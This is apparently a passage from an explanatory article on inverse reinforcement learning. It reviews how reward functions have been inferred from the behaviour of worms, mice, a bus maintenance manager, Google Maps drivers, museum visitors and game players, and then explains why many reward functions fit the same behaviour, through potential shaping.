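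Starved worms scattered over the cooler parts of the plate. The values inferred for them dipped at 20°C, where those of fed worms peaked, and gave no sign of directed migration. The starved worms used something like what engineers call proportional control, responding only to the temperature, while the fed worms also responded to its rate of change. Starved worms still crawled along lines of constant temperature. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this habit may be innate, and that directed migration depends on having learned to associate a temperature with food. They leave both ideas to be tested in later experiments.

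The study's most convincing evidence comes from worms with missing neurons. Worms without AFD neurons moved toward the cold, and the value inferred for them rose as the temperature fell, with no clear dependence on dT. AFD neurons respond to dT, so one would expect that dependence to disappear without them, and the fitting procedure did not force this result. However, AWC neurons also respond to dT, and worms without them behaved normally, which complicates this explanation. The analysis also reveals little about sharp turns, which are too brief to contribute much data.

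*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists several other early studies that inferred a single reward function for freely moving animals. One used the inferred rewards to explain how pigeons fly in flocks, and another found that male and female shearwaters, a kind of seabird, preferred different migration routes. A third mapped the rewards of rats in a square enclosure before and after training. Like the worm study, they all assume that one reward function explains everything the animal does during the recording. That assumption is reasonable for a worm over an hour, but less so for an animal that eats, rests and explores in the same session.

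### One labyrinth, several goals

Much of the work on changing goals uses a single set of recordings, which Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. They let mice move freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth that branches like a tree, with 127 nodes made up of 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten mice were short of water, and for them one dead end had a port that delivered a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten were not short of water and had no port. All the mice could return to a home cage at the entrance.

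A single reward function based on location does badly here, because a thirsty mouse may head for the port on one visit to a junction and for the cage on the next. The 90-second rule adds to the problem, because the port is useless for that long after a drink, and how long ago the mouse drank can't be worked out from its location.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift over time:

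rₜ(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each u is a "goal map" that gives a reward to every node, and each α is the weight on that map at time t. The weights take a small random step from one second to the next, so the mixture of goals changes gradually. With 127 nodes and 20 time steps, two goal maps and their weights need 294 parameters, whereas a separate reward for each node at each time step would need 2,540. The rest of the model is the causal-entropy version of IRL, with soft values.

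All the runs share one set of weights, so they have to follow a similar course. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to pick out similar runs, which left 200 by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others. The selection also removed roughly the first 25 runs of each mouse, when it was still learning the labyrinth. Every mouse made more than a hundred runs, so the 200 are at most a fifth of the runs the thirsty mice made that night.

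The thirsty mice had two goal maps, one with its peak at the water port and the other with its peak at home. The weight on the water map was high at the start of a run and then fell, and after about six seconds home became the more rewarding place. The other mice also had a home map, but their second map gave some reward to many nodes across the labyrinth, with a very low reward at home and a very high reward at a node near the entrance. Ashwood and colleagues named it the "explore" map. This may overinterpret the map, because a mouse with a low reward at home and a high one just inside the entrance would leave home whether or not it wanted to explore.

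In both groups, changing rewards predicted held-out runs far better than fixed rewards did. The second group also served as a control, because those mice were not thirsty and had no water port. For them, the method inferred about the same reward at the node where the port would have been as at the average node, so it did not falsely infer a reward for water.

### Goals that switch

A mouse could change its goal abruptly even if its thirst builds up gradually. Zhu and colleagues built such abrupt switches into a method called hierarchical inverse Q-learning. In their model, the mouse has exactly one of a few goals at each step, and each goal has its own reward function. The probability of switching to another goal depends only on the current one, so the goals form a Markov chain, which the analyst cannot observe.

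The analyst must infer the goals and the rewards together. The method starts with a guess at the reward functions and estimates how likely each goal was at each step. It then refits each reward function, giving most weight to the steps where its goal was likely, and repeats the cycle. Suppose a mouse would turn left at a junction 90 per cent of the time if its goal were "thirsty" and 20 per cent of the time if it were "tired". If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "thirsty" after a left turn is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. The full calculation also uses the turns before and after. Zhu and colleagues refitted the reward functions with inverse action-value iteration.

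When set to infer two goals, the method divided the thirsty mice's runs into "thirsty" and "tired" phases and the other mice's runs into "exploring" and "tired" phases. Once thirsty mice had turned for home, they rarely went back for water on the same run. The method also predicted held-out runs better than dynamic IRL did in both groups, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that changes of goal are better described as abrupt than as gradual.

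The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps, though. The two methods use different choice rules, and dynamic IRL assigns rewards to nodes, whereas hierarchical inverse Q-learning assigns them to each action at each node. Rewards for each action can reproduce almost any pattern of turns. Switching also cannot explain why Zhu and colleagues' method did better in the simulated grid, where there was a single fixed reward. On the labyrinth data, their method still did better under a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

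The "exploring" goal is also odd, because it would usually end too soon for a mouse to explore much. In the fitted Markov chain, a mouse that was exploring was more likely to switch to "tired" at the next step than to keep exploring, so a spell of exploring would last less than two steps on average.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. The water moved to the other spout once a mouse was choosing correctly on 75 per cent of recent trials. The state in this model consists of the mouse's last three choices and their results. The researchers found three "intentions":

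| Intention | What the mouse tends to do | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after a drink and switches after a miss | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stays after a drink and chooses at random after a miss | 64% |
| Exploration | Switches whatever happened last time | 56% |

These clear differences in behaviour needn't reflect differences in what the mouse wants. A mouse that switches spouts after every trial may want water just as much as one that stays after a drink, and may be switching to check whether the water has moved. The model can represent a change in behaviour only as a change in reward, so a change of strategy also appears as a change in reward.

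In hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the mouse's location has no direct effect on which goal comes next. Ke and colleagues argue that it should, because a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the port will probably look for something else to do, whereas one far from the port has been away for a while and may be thirsty again. Their method, SWIRL, makes the chance of switching goals depend on location. It also lets the reward depend on the last few nodes as well as the present one, and they report that including this history improved the model's account of real animals' behaviour.

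Some of that improvement may come from inertia, as with the worms. A model given only the present node cannot distinguish a mouse on its way in from one on its way out, but adding even one earlier node reveals the direction. If running mice tend to keep running, knowing the direction will improve predictions whatever their goals are. Sheng and colleagues also point out that a history of two nodes turns 127 states into 127², or 16,129, and that longer histories soon become impractical.

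Two nodes are far too few to show whether 90 seconds have passed since the last drink. Sheng and colleagues' own method, PRISM, replaces the fixed window with a recurrent neural network. The network updates a running summary of the recording at every step and uses it to estimate the mouse's current goal, while inverse action-value iteration infers a reward function for each goal. SWIRL and PRISM do not need matched runs, so Sheng and colleagues could use 238 500-step stretches from the thirsty mice. They found three goals. One was to go from the entrance to the water port, another was to return to the entrance, and the third, which they called exploration, had no clear destination.

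PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, and SWIRL's was −0.73. These figures are the average logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the mouse's actual move. If the logarithms are natural, PRISM typically gave that move a probability of 52 per cent and SWIRL 48 per cent. Random guessing among the four possible moves would give 25 per cent. The figures for dynamic IRL and hierarchical inverse Q-learning come from the selected shorter runs, so they shouldn't be ranked with these two.

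PRISM's lead over SWIRL may be partly an artefact. As Sheng and colleagues describe the method, the network receives the mouse's present move along with its location, and the resulting estimate of the goal then helps to predict that same move. It therefore gets a hint of the answer. SWIRL's switching rule uses only the previous goal and the location. A hint like this would be more useful with more goals to choose from, and PRISM's score does keep rising as goals are added:

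| Number of goals | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

More goals also make the model more flexible, so the rise doesn't prove that the hint matters. But the rise does mean that the score can't be used to determine how many goals a mouse has. Sheng and colleagues chose three because seeking water and going home are the two obvious events in the task, because the gains were smaller from the fourth goal onwards, and because SWIRL's main results also used three.

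### Does a better score mean a better reward?

A model can predict an animal's moves very well and still have the wrong reward function. Simulations show this most clearly, because the researchers know the true reward. Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that moved around a grid, either heading for a destination or giving up and going back. Their method predicted the agent's moves better than dynamic IRL did. They also used the true rewards to measure how far the value of each learned policy was from the value of the agent's real policy. When the agent was heading for its destination, this error was 2.97 for dynamic IRL at one of its settings and 5.58 for their own method. Dynamic IRL did struggle when the agent was giving up.

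Sheng and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which the agent gave up more readily the more often it had met a barrier. PRISM predicted the agent's moves better than any other method, but a model with only one reward function had a slightly lower error on the first goal (2.06 against PRISM's 2.40).

Naming a goal doesn't show that the reward is right either. Researchers choose the names knowing that the labyrinth has a water port and a cage, and they sometimes choose the number of goals with names in mind. Sheng and colleagues object to larger numbers because the extra goals break the runs into pieces they cannot name. Zhu and colleagues found two or three goals statistically reasonable for the mice with two spouts, and picked three because they were easier to interpret biologically. A named goal can also fit several motives. A mouse that leaves the port for its cage may be tired, as the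 label suggests, but it may instead feel safer there or have learned that the port stays dry for a while after a drink.

Agreement between methods is somewhat better evidence, although the methods share most of their assumptions. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* compares labyrinth reward maps from several methods with a "perfect" set that the researchers made by hand. In this set, the water map has a reward of 1 at the port, the home map has 1 at the cage, and the exploration map has 0.3 everywhere. The paper's own maps have a correlation of about 0.4 with this set, as do the maps it treats as "effective ground truth", which came from an earlier IRL method. The researchers take this agreement as a sign that these maps are valid.

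The comparison shows that the methods put their largest rewards in sensible places. But the perfect set is a guess about what a thirsty mouse would want, and with a correlation of 0.4 it accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in the inferred maps. The rest could be noise, or it could reflect real features of mouse behaviour that the perfect set leaves out. In a simulated grid with known rewards, the same method reached a correlation of 0.96.

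### Hunting and learning

Dynamic IRL left out the runs in which mice were still learning the labyrinth. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied learning, as well as hunting, in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*. Their framework can infer goals that switch suddenly or change gradually with experience. In mice catching crickets, they found a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a trial. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed as the animals learned.

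Jha and colleagues tested their models on held-out actions, as the labyrinth studies did, and also had them generate long stretches of behaviour, which reproduced key features of the animals' performance. Generating long stretches is a harder test than predicting one move at a time, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes instead of starting each move from the real mouse's position. Passing this test makes the model more credible as a description of how mice hunt, though a model with the wrong reward could in principle pass it too.

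The result on learning is harder to interpret, because a mouse that has learned what a cue means may still want the same things as before. An analyst who assumes that the mouse knew the labyrinth from the start will mistake its learning for a change in its rewards. Distinguishing the two would require a model of what the mouse believes at each stage. This is less of a problem when experienced mice hunt crickets, because their knowledge of crickets probably changes little within a trial.

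### Continuous movement

A labyrinth divides behaviour into separate choices, but most movement is continuous. One solution is to divide the movement into types, as Wu and colleagues did with mice exploring an arena without explicit rewards. They used ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and treated each type as a state and the choice of the next type as an action. Rewards in this model are for changes from one type of movement to another, for instance from sniffing to grooming, and not for anything in the arena. The researchers also compared the inferred rewards with dopamine recordings.

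The drawback is that a mouse can do two things at once. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* represents movement as a mixture of "motifs", which are features φ(s,a) that a model learns from the way one state leads to the next. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its motifs:

Q(s,a) = u₁(t)φ₁(s,a) + u₂(t)φ₂(s,a) + …

The weights u change smoothly over time. A mouse that turns while grooming can have positive weights on both a turning motif and a grooming motif, whereas a method that assigns a single label could capture only one of them.

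The researchers tried this on video of freely moving mice. The state was the position of eight points on the body, and the action was their velocity from one frame to the next, at 30 frames a second. A small neural network predicted a human observer's behaviour labels more accurately from the motif weights than from the outputs of three other methods. The researchers also studied a macaque that copied figures on a touchscreen. Motifs learned from simple shapes and practised figures gave good matches for 80 per cent of its strokes in new figures, compared with 85 per cent for a method that relied on human labels and 65 per cent for an untrained version of the model.

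However, the researchers did not infer rewards in either case. Computing a reward from the motif weights requires summing over every possible action, which they can do for the few moves at a junction but not for a continuous range of velocities. They therefore recovered rewards only for the labyrinth and the simulated grid. For the freely moving mice, they describe how the animals combine movements but do not explain what the movements are for.

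### Animals in pairs

Inference becomes harder when animals respond to one another, because an animal's choice then depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose two mice get water only if they go to the same place, and one of them expects its partner to go left 80 per cent of the time. That mouse can expect an average of 0.8 drinks from going left and 0.2 from going right, so it has reason to go left even if it prefers neither side. An analyst who ignored the partner would wrongly infer that the mouse prefers the left.

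Some researchers have adapted single-animal models to groups. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020), for example, uses the same kind of linearly solvable model as the worm study, with a cost for departing from passive movement. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, instead treat each animal as a separate decision-maker with its own reward function. They calculate the value of an animal's action by averaging over what its partner might do:

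Q̄(s,a) = Σ μ(b|s) Q(s,a,b), summing over the partner's possible actions b

Here μ(b|s) is the probability that the animal assigns to its partner's action b. The animal then makes noisy choices based on Q̄, much as in softmax choice. The researchers can't observe μ, so they estimate it from what the partner did. This assumes that each animal predicts the other accurately, which seems more plausible for mice that have trained together than for strangers.

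Zhang and colleagues applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same reward zone to be rewarded. With training, one mouse in each pair became a leader and the other a follower. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers let the inferred reward depend only on a mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. In the pair they show in detail, the leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own position. Followers' inferred rewards rose steeply when the partner was close, and at short distances they differed significantly from leaders' (p = 0.026), though five pairs is a small sample.

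In simulated games where the players could move continuously, the correlation between the rewards the method inferred and the true rewards ranged from 0.83 in a cooperative game to 0.34 for one player in a competitive game. Zhang and colleagues claim only to find rewards compatible with each animal's behaviour, not its one true reward. They also warn against relying on the estimates for situations that the recordings hardly cover.

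Followers in the mouse task get nothing unless both mice are in the same zone, so they have a reason to stay near their partners whether or not they like company. The model's reward has separate terms for position and distance, and no sum of these can fully express the rule that both mice must be in the right place together. The distance term may therefore be approximating the rule, although the most natural reading is that followers like to be near their partners. A follower might also stay close because it doesn't know which zone to go to and its partner does.

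## What has it inferred about people?

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided, for each bus, whether to keep its engine or put in a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine too early wastes money, but waiting too long risks a breakdown with passengers on board. Rust used about ten years of these decisions to infer what Zurcher thought an ageing engine cost the company. Zurcher suited the method better than a mouse new to a maze because he had more than 20 years' experience, so Rust could reasonably assume that he had finished learning.

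### Costs behind a manager's decisions

The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement, x, counted in steps of 5,000 miles. If Zurcher keeps the engine, the mileage rises by zero, one or two steps in the next month, with probabilities that Rust estimated from the odometer readings. If he replaces it, the mileage goes back to zero. The rewards are costs with a minus sign:

r(x, keep) = −0.001θx

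r(x, replace) = −RC

RC is the cost of a replacement, and θ sets how fast running costs rise with mileage. Running costs include maintenance, fuel, insurance, and Zurcher's sense of the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. A cost that is the same for every engine cannot affect the choice, so Rust set the running cost of a new engine at zero and inferred only the increase.

The main analysis covered 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions, of which only 60 were replacements. Across the whole fleet, Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000, so he was not following a fixed limit. Rust's model accounts for this variation with hidden influences, which could include a driver's report that a bus was running well or a workshop with no free bays.

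Rust fitted the model at two fixed values of the monthly discount factor. At γ = 0.9999, Zurcher cares about costs years ahead almost as much as about this month's. At γ = 0, he considers only the current month. The last row of the table converts the costs into dollars, using the $8,062 that a replacement actually cost on average:

| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, RC | 9.76 | 7.31 |
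| Rise in running costs, θ | 2.63 | 70.28 |
| Extra running cost per month at 200,000 miles | about $87 | about $3,100 |

The same decisions imply running costs about 36 times higher if Zurcher considered only the current month. Running costs would then have to be very high that month to justify replacing an engine, whereas a manager who looks ahead would replace it to avoid years of small extra costs.

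The far-sighted model fitted better, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Rust clearly rejected γ = 0 when he combined all the buses, but another of his tests showed that the newer and older buses differed too much to combine. Separate tests gave p-values of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the data for the older buses, found errors in the original processing and got 0.078. A fuller replication with the same title repeated all 12 of Rust's estimates and the six main tests, and produced essentially the same p-values as his. The better reason to believe that Zurcher looked ahead is probably that it would be strange for someone running a garage to ignore the next month.

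Rust wanted to learn the costs themselves, partly to work out how the price of engines would affect the company's demand for them. But he had no records of monthly maintenance costs or breakdowns, so he could not check the costs he inferred. He tried several shapes for the cost curve and could not reject any of them with statistical tests. He chose two, partly because they were simple and agreed with what he already believed about buses.

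### Predicting routes

According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL to a real-world problem is in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2024) modelled the world's roads as a decision process with 200 million states, in which each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. They fitted the reward to 110 million trips and checked it on another 10 million. A neural network calculated part of the reward from features such as travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit, and each stretch of road also had its own adjustment. The model had 360 million parameters.

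Barnes and colleagues report a relative improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in route quality, measured as the share of trips on which the model's best route exactly matches the traveller's. Exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent for driving worldwide, and from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent for mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in certain cities. The comparison was with a system that minimised travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

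The model applies soft values only to the next ten choices and assumes that the driver will follow the single best route after that. With no limit on the number of noisy choices, this method becomes maximum-entropy IRL, and with a limit of one it becomes Bayesian IRL with an ordinary maximum. A limit of ten gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may think this way too, considering every route over a short distance and approximating the rest. But in nine test cities, the ten-step model matched 50.3 per cent of drivers' routes, compared with 50.1 per cent for maximum-entropy IRL, and the researchers counted any p-value below 0.122 as significant. Such a small difference is very weak evidence about how drivers plan, though the gain in speed is a good reason to use the limit.

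It is also unclear how much of the reward describes what drivers like. In the same nine cities, a reward that was a weighted sum of road features matched 45.5 per cent of driving routes. Giving each stretch of road its own weight raised this to 49.3 per cent, so most of the improvement over the simpler reward came from facts about particular roads. Some of the weights made up for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and people drove through it. The model learned a large positive adjustment for that stretch, which corrected the map but doesn't show that drivers liked the road. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, many of whom were presumably following its directions, so some of the inferred preferences may reflect the app's own earlier advice.

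These problems matter little for the practical aim of recommending routes, because an adjustment that corrects a map error is useful whatever it measures. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* points out that the learned reward also carries over to new destinations, since only the end point changes. The 10 million test trips are strong evidence that the model predicts routes, but they don't reliably show how many extra minutes a driver would spend to avoid a hill. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect people's true preferences.

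Rusu and colleagues had far less data for their museum study. They used the paths of 26 visitors to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, which ten cameras had recorded from above. They divided the floor into squares 30 centimetres wide and described each square by its distance from each of the 13 exhibits and its position in the room. Each square's 15 features define a point in a curved space, and the model learns a second point, θ. The reward of a square is −½d², where d is the distance between the two points, so squares whose features lie closer to θ have higher rewards.

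Rusu and colleagues tuned the models on four of the 26 paths and tested them on another four. For each model, they generated ten walks from every test visitor's starting point and measured how far these strayed from the real path. The curved model had the lowest average error. It has only 15 parameters, far fewer than the neural network. The ordinary weighted-sum model also has 15, so the number of parameters cannot explain why the curved model did better than that one.

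Four paths are enough to rule out a model that fails badly, but not to rank models that perform similarly. If two models were equally good, one of them would beat the other on all four paths by chance one time in eight. Rusu and colleagues also compared several models, including versions with different curvatures, which makes a lucky winner more likely. The many steps in each path aren't independent tests, because they come from the same visitor. Testing on each of the 26 visitors in turn, after training on the others, would have made better use of the data.

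The researchers used a second check to help interpret the reward. In the curved model, the effect of being near one exhibit can depend on the distance to another. They measured this interaction for all 78 pairs of exhibits and compared it with how often visitors who came close to one exhibit also came close to the other. The correlation was 0.52, and it remained significant after they allowed for exhibits appearing in more than one pair (p = 0.003). This is the study's most interesting result, but it has limits. The weighted-sum model showed no such correlation, but it couldn't have, because its interactions are always zero. The comparison also drew on the same small set of visitors, so it doesn't show that other visitors would link the same exhibits. Like the single-reward models of mice, the curved model cannot represent a change of goal, such as when a visitor has finished looking at a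 favourite vase.

### Separating costs from noise

Unlike Zurcher, who could read the mileage off the odometer, a person crossing rocky ground can only estimate where the next foothold is, and their foot will not land exactly where they aim it. Researchers who study movement usually call their version of IRL "inverse optimal control". Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, argue that it should use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which people act on a belief about the state because they can't see it. The analyst then has to infer a person's cost function together with their perceptual noise, motor noise and what they expected beforehand.

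Suppose someone reaches for targets that appear to the left or right of a starting point, typically about 10 centimetres away. When a target is exactly 10 centimetres away, their hand travels only 8 centimetres on average. They could be stopping short to save effort. If they minimise the square of the distance they miss by plus c times the square of the reach's length, the best reach is the target's distance divided by 1 + c, which gives 8 centimetres when c = 0.25.

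Blurred vision could explain it equally well. If each glimpse of the target has a typical error of 5 centimetres, a sensible person will shift their estimate towards the middle, where targets are most common. With bell-shaped distributions, the best estimate is the glimpse multiplied by 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8. The hand again travels 8 centimetres, and an analyst who assumed perfect vision would infer a dislike of effort that the person doesn't have.

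Blurred vision would make the reaches vary by about 0.8 × 5 = 4 centimetres from one attempt to the next, while effort alone would not make them vary at all. But an unsteady hand could produce the same scatter, so the analyst needs to change the task to tell the causes apart. Blurring the target further should shorten the reaches if vision is the cause, and attaching a weight to the hand should shorten them if effort is. Matthias Schultheis, Dominik Straub and Constantin Rothkopf published a method in 2021 that adapts inverse optimal control to the kinds of noise in human perception and movement.

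This work aims to learn about people, not just to predict their movements. Rothkopf and Hayhoe's main example is walking over rough ground. Walkers look about 1.5 seconds ahead on average and plan at least five steps in advance. They will take a longer path to avoid climbing up and down, and how far they will detour depends on their leg length. Researchers can measure leg length without observing a person's choices, so if an inferred cost of climbing varied with it in the right way, the cost would probably correspond to something real. Walkers also look down more when the ground gets rougher. A researcher who assumed that walkers could already see every foothold would have no explanation for these glances, and might wrongly infer that people find looking at rocks rewarding.

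Rothkopf and Hayhoe argue for inverse models more than they test them. They recommend laboratory tasks that keep the main elements of natural behaviour but let the experimenter control how uncertain people are. The reaching example needs such a task too, because we may not be able to tell the effects of effort from those of blur using recordings of ordinary reaches.

### Mistakes, missing options and group averages

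Experimenters can also set a goal themselves and see whether IRL finds it. In *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2024) gave 160 people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Everyone was new to the puzzle, knew which arrangement to reach and could earn a bonus for doing well. After each move, some people also saw a message rating it good or bad. Those who saw the messages solved 91.5 per cent of their practice puzzles, compared with 58 per cent for people who had no help.

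The four-disk puzzle has 81 possible arrangements, which fall into three linked regions. Gupta and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to infer a reward for each arrangement from the last five practice puzzles. For people without feedback, the inferred rewards were in the target's region and also in the region on the wrong side, where nobody had any reason to want the disks. The researchers attribute the rewards in the wrong region mainly to failed attempts, and the differences between the groups shrank when they used only solved puzzles. The reward maps are therefore useful for studying learning because they show where people went wrong, but they don't show what people were trying to achieve.

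Gupta and colleagues also concluded that people treat the feedback "good move" as a sign of long-term success, not as a small reward in itself. But they note that their model makes the same predictions as one in which feedback directly influences the choice of move without changing the person's estimate of its value. People's choices therefore cannot be used to distinguish between these two explanations.

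In *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning for telehealth*, Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024) studied whether patients at an immunology clinic in Brisbane preferred video or in-person appointments. The clinic decided which kind each patient got, so patients could only choose whether to attend. From 1,026 patients' records, the researchers inferred a reward of −0.71 for a video appointment and −0.76 for one in person, which they interpreted as a slight preference for video.

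Attendance is weak evidence of what patients prefer. In the model, a patient who attends has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to the other kind of appointment, so patients can hardly use attendance to choose between them. The fitted model even predicted that patients would be about 2 per cent more likely to miss a video appointment, which conflicts with an earlier analysis of the same data. The rewards also depend on the clinic experts' estimates of what happens next, such as a 55 per cent chance of leaving the clinic after a missed appointment. The largest apparent preference, among patients who paid privately, is based on only eight people. Snoswell and colleagues wanted both to measure preferences and to predict attendance, and they leave testing the model on further patients to later work. They also mention much more direct evidence of preferences, from a survey that offered similar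 patients a choice and found a general preference for video.

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used a cooking game to study altruism and test whether an AI agent could learn a group's values by watching its members. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player made onion soup next to another cook, whose onions were further from the stove. Players did not know that this cook was a computer program. They could pass it onions, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup. In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup on average and White players shared 0.14. The difference was less than half the standard deviation within either group, so many White players shared more than many Latino players.

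IRL inferred a higher reward for sharing in the Latino group, which is hardly surprising because that group shared more. The inferred reward tells us something new only if it predicts what people do in other situations. Oliveira and colleagues tested simulated agents with each group's reward function in six new kitchens and in a game about donating money. The agent trained on Latino players was more generous in all of them. However, no people played the donation game, and the researchers decided by hand to treat money in that game like onions in the kitchen game.

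The reward may not reflect a lasting value. Players who received help in the second round shared more in the third, while those who received none shared about as much as before, and the difference between White and Latino players was significant only in the first round. Sharing also cost players no money. Oliveira and colleagues propose testing the donation game on both groups, and they warn that a single game may miss much of what a culture values. They cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local form of gift-giving.

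## Why do many reward functions explain the same behaviour?

Suppose a mouse always turns left at a junction where water is two steps away on the left and four on the right, and each trial ends with the first drink. The mouse may turn left because it values water, but it would make the same turn if water meant nothing to it and each step gave a reward of −1, because going left ends the trial sooner. It would also turn left if it received a reward of 1 for whatever it did and 0 for anything else. A reward of zero everywhere also fits these turns, as it would fit any other behaviour.

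In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when the animal's action in each state leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. These conditions are inequalities, so many reward functions can satisfy them. Doubling a reward function that satisfies them, or adding two such functions together, gives another that does. The zero reward also satisfies them, because it makes all actions equally good.

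Perfect choices also reveal very little about the options an animal rejects. If a mouse always drinks from the leftmost of three spouts, we can't tell whether it prefers the middle spout to the right one. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless there is only one state with two actions, some reward functions share the same optimal actions but rank the other policies differently.

Noisy choices are more informative than deterministic ones. Suppose the mouse visits the left, middle and right spouts on 70, 20 and 10 per cent of trials. Under softmax choice at a temperature of 1, the left spout is worth ln(70/20) = 1.25 more than the middle one, which is worth ln(20/10) = 0.69 more than the right one. The analyst knows the size of each gap as well as the order of the spouts. However, as Rawat and Rust point out, these are only differences in Q. The choice frequencies don't show how much of each difference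 comes from the immediate reward and how much from what the animal expects afterwards.

### The family of compatible rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that produces a given softmax policy when the animal uses soft values. If λ is the temperature (written σ earlier), they are

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + f(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) f(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

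Here f can be any function that assigns a number to each state. It is unrelated to the feature counts, which were also written as f.

The proof starts from the soft Bellman equations, now with the temperature included:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summing over the actions open in s

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Taking the logarithm of the last equation gives λ ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the first equation for Q and rearranging gives

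r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

So any reward function that produces the policy belongs to the family, with its own value function as f.

It remains to show that every f works. Choose any f, calculate r from the formula, and try f as the value function. The terms in γ cancel, which leaves Q(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + f(s). Putting this into the second equation gives

λ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = f(s) + λ ln Σ π(a|s) = f(s)

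because the probabilities add up to 1. The function f therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equations. These have only one solution when γ is below 1, so f must be the value function, and the third equation then returns the original policy.

The 60-junction maze has 180 rewards, but the policy has only 120 independent numbers, so the rewards can vary in 60 independent ways without changing the policy. In the formula, these correspond to the values of f, one for each junction. One of the 60 is harmless, since adding the same number to f everywhere only adds a constant to every reward. The other 59 can change which actions appear rewarding.

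Setting f to zero everywhere gives r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s), which Rawat and Rust describe as a trivial estimate. It fits the behaviour perfectly, but it is only the turning frequencies on a logarithmic scale.

More data would not resolve this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues simulated an agent with ten states and five actions, then inferred its rewards from its exact policy and the exact transition probabilities. The inferred rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true rewards.

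### Potential shaping

Any two members of the family differ by h(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′), where h is the difference between their f functions. Adding a term of this form to a reward is called potential shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential shaping never changes the optimal policy. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it or adding a constant, can alter the optimal policy in some environment.

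Shaping doesn't change behaviour because the rewards it adds and subtracts cancel out. Suppose h is 2 in state B and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Shaping then adds 2 to the reward for any action the animal takes in B and subtracts 1.8 from the reward for any action that takes it there. These cancel because the animal receives the 2 one step after the subtraction, and 2 received one step later is worth 1.8 now. An animal that starts in B gets the 2 without the earlier subtraction, but this happens whatever it chooses, so its choices don't change either.

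Skalse and Abate show that the same freedom exists when the animal makes softmax choices but computes values with an ordinary maximum. This freedom therefore also affects the labyrinth studies that used inverse action-value iteration.

Even a record of the animal learning may not remove the ambiguity. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that starts with different expectations. Suppose one mouse expects 2 from every action in B before ever going there. Another expects 0, but gets an extra 1.8 for each step into B and loses 2 for each step it takes from there. The two mice make the same prediction errors throughout, and if they choose actions by a rule such as softmax, they behave identically. A new mouse that keeps heading for the far end of a maze might therefore find the trip rewarding, or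 it might just have started with high expectations.

### A two-state example

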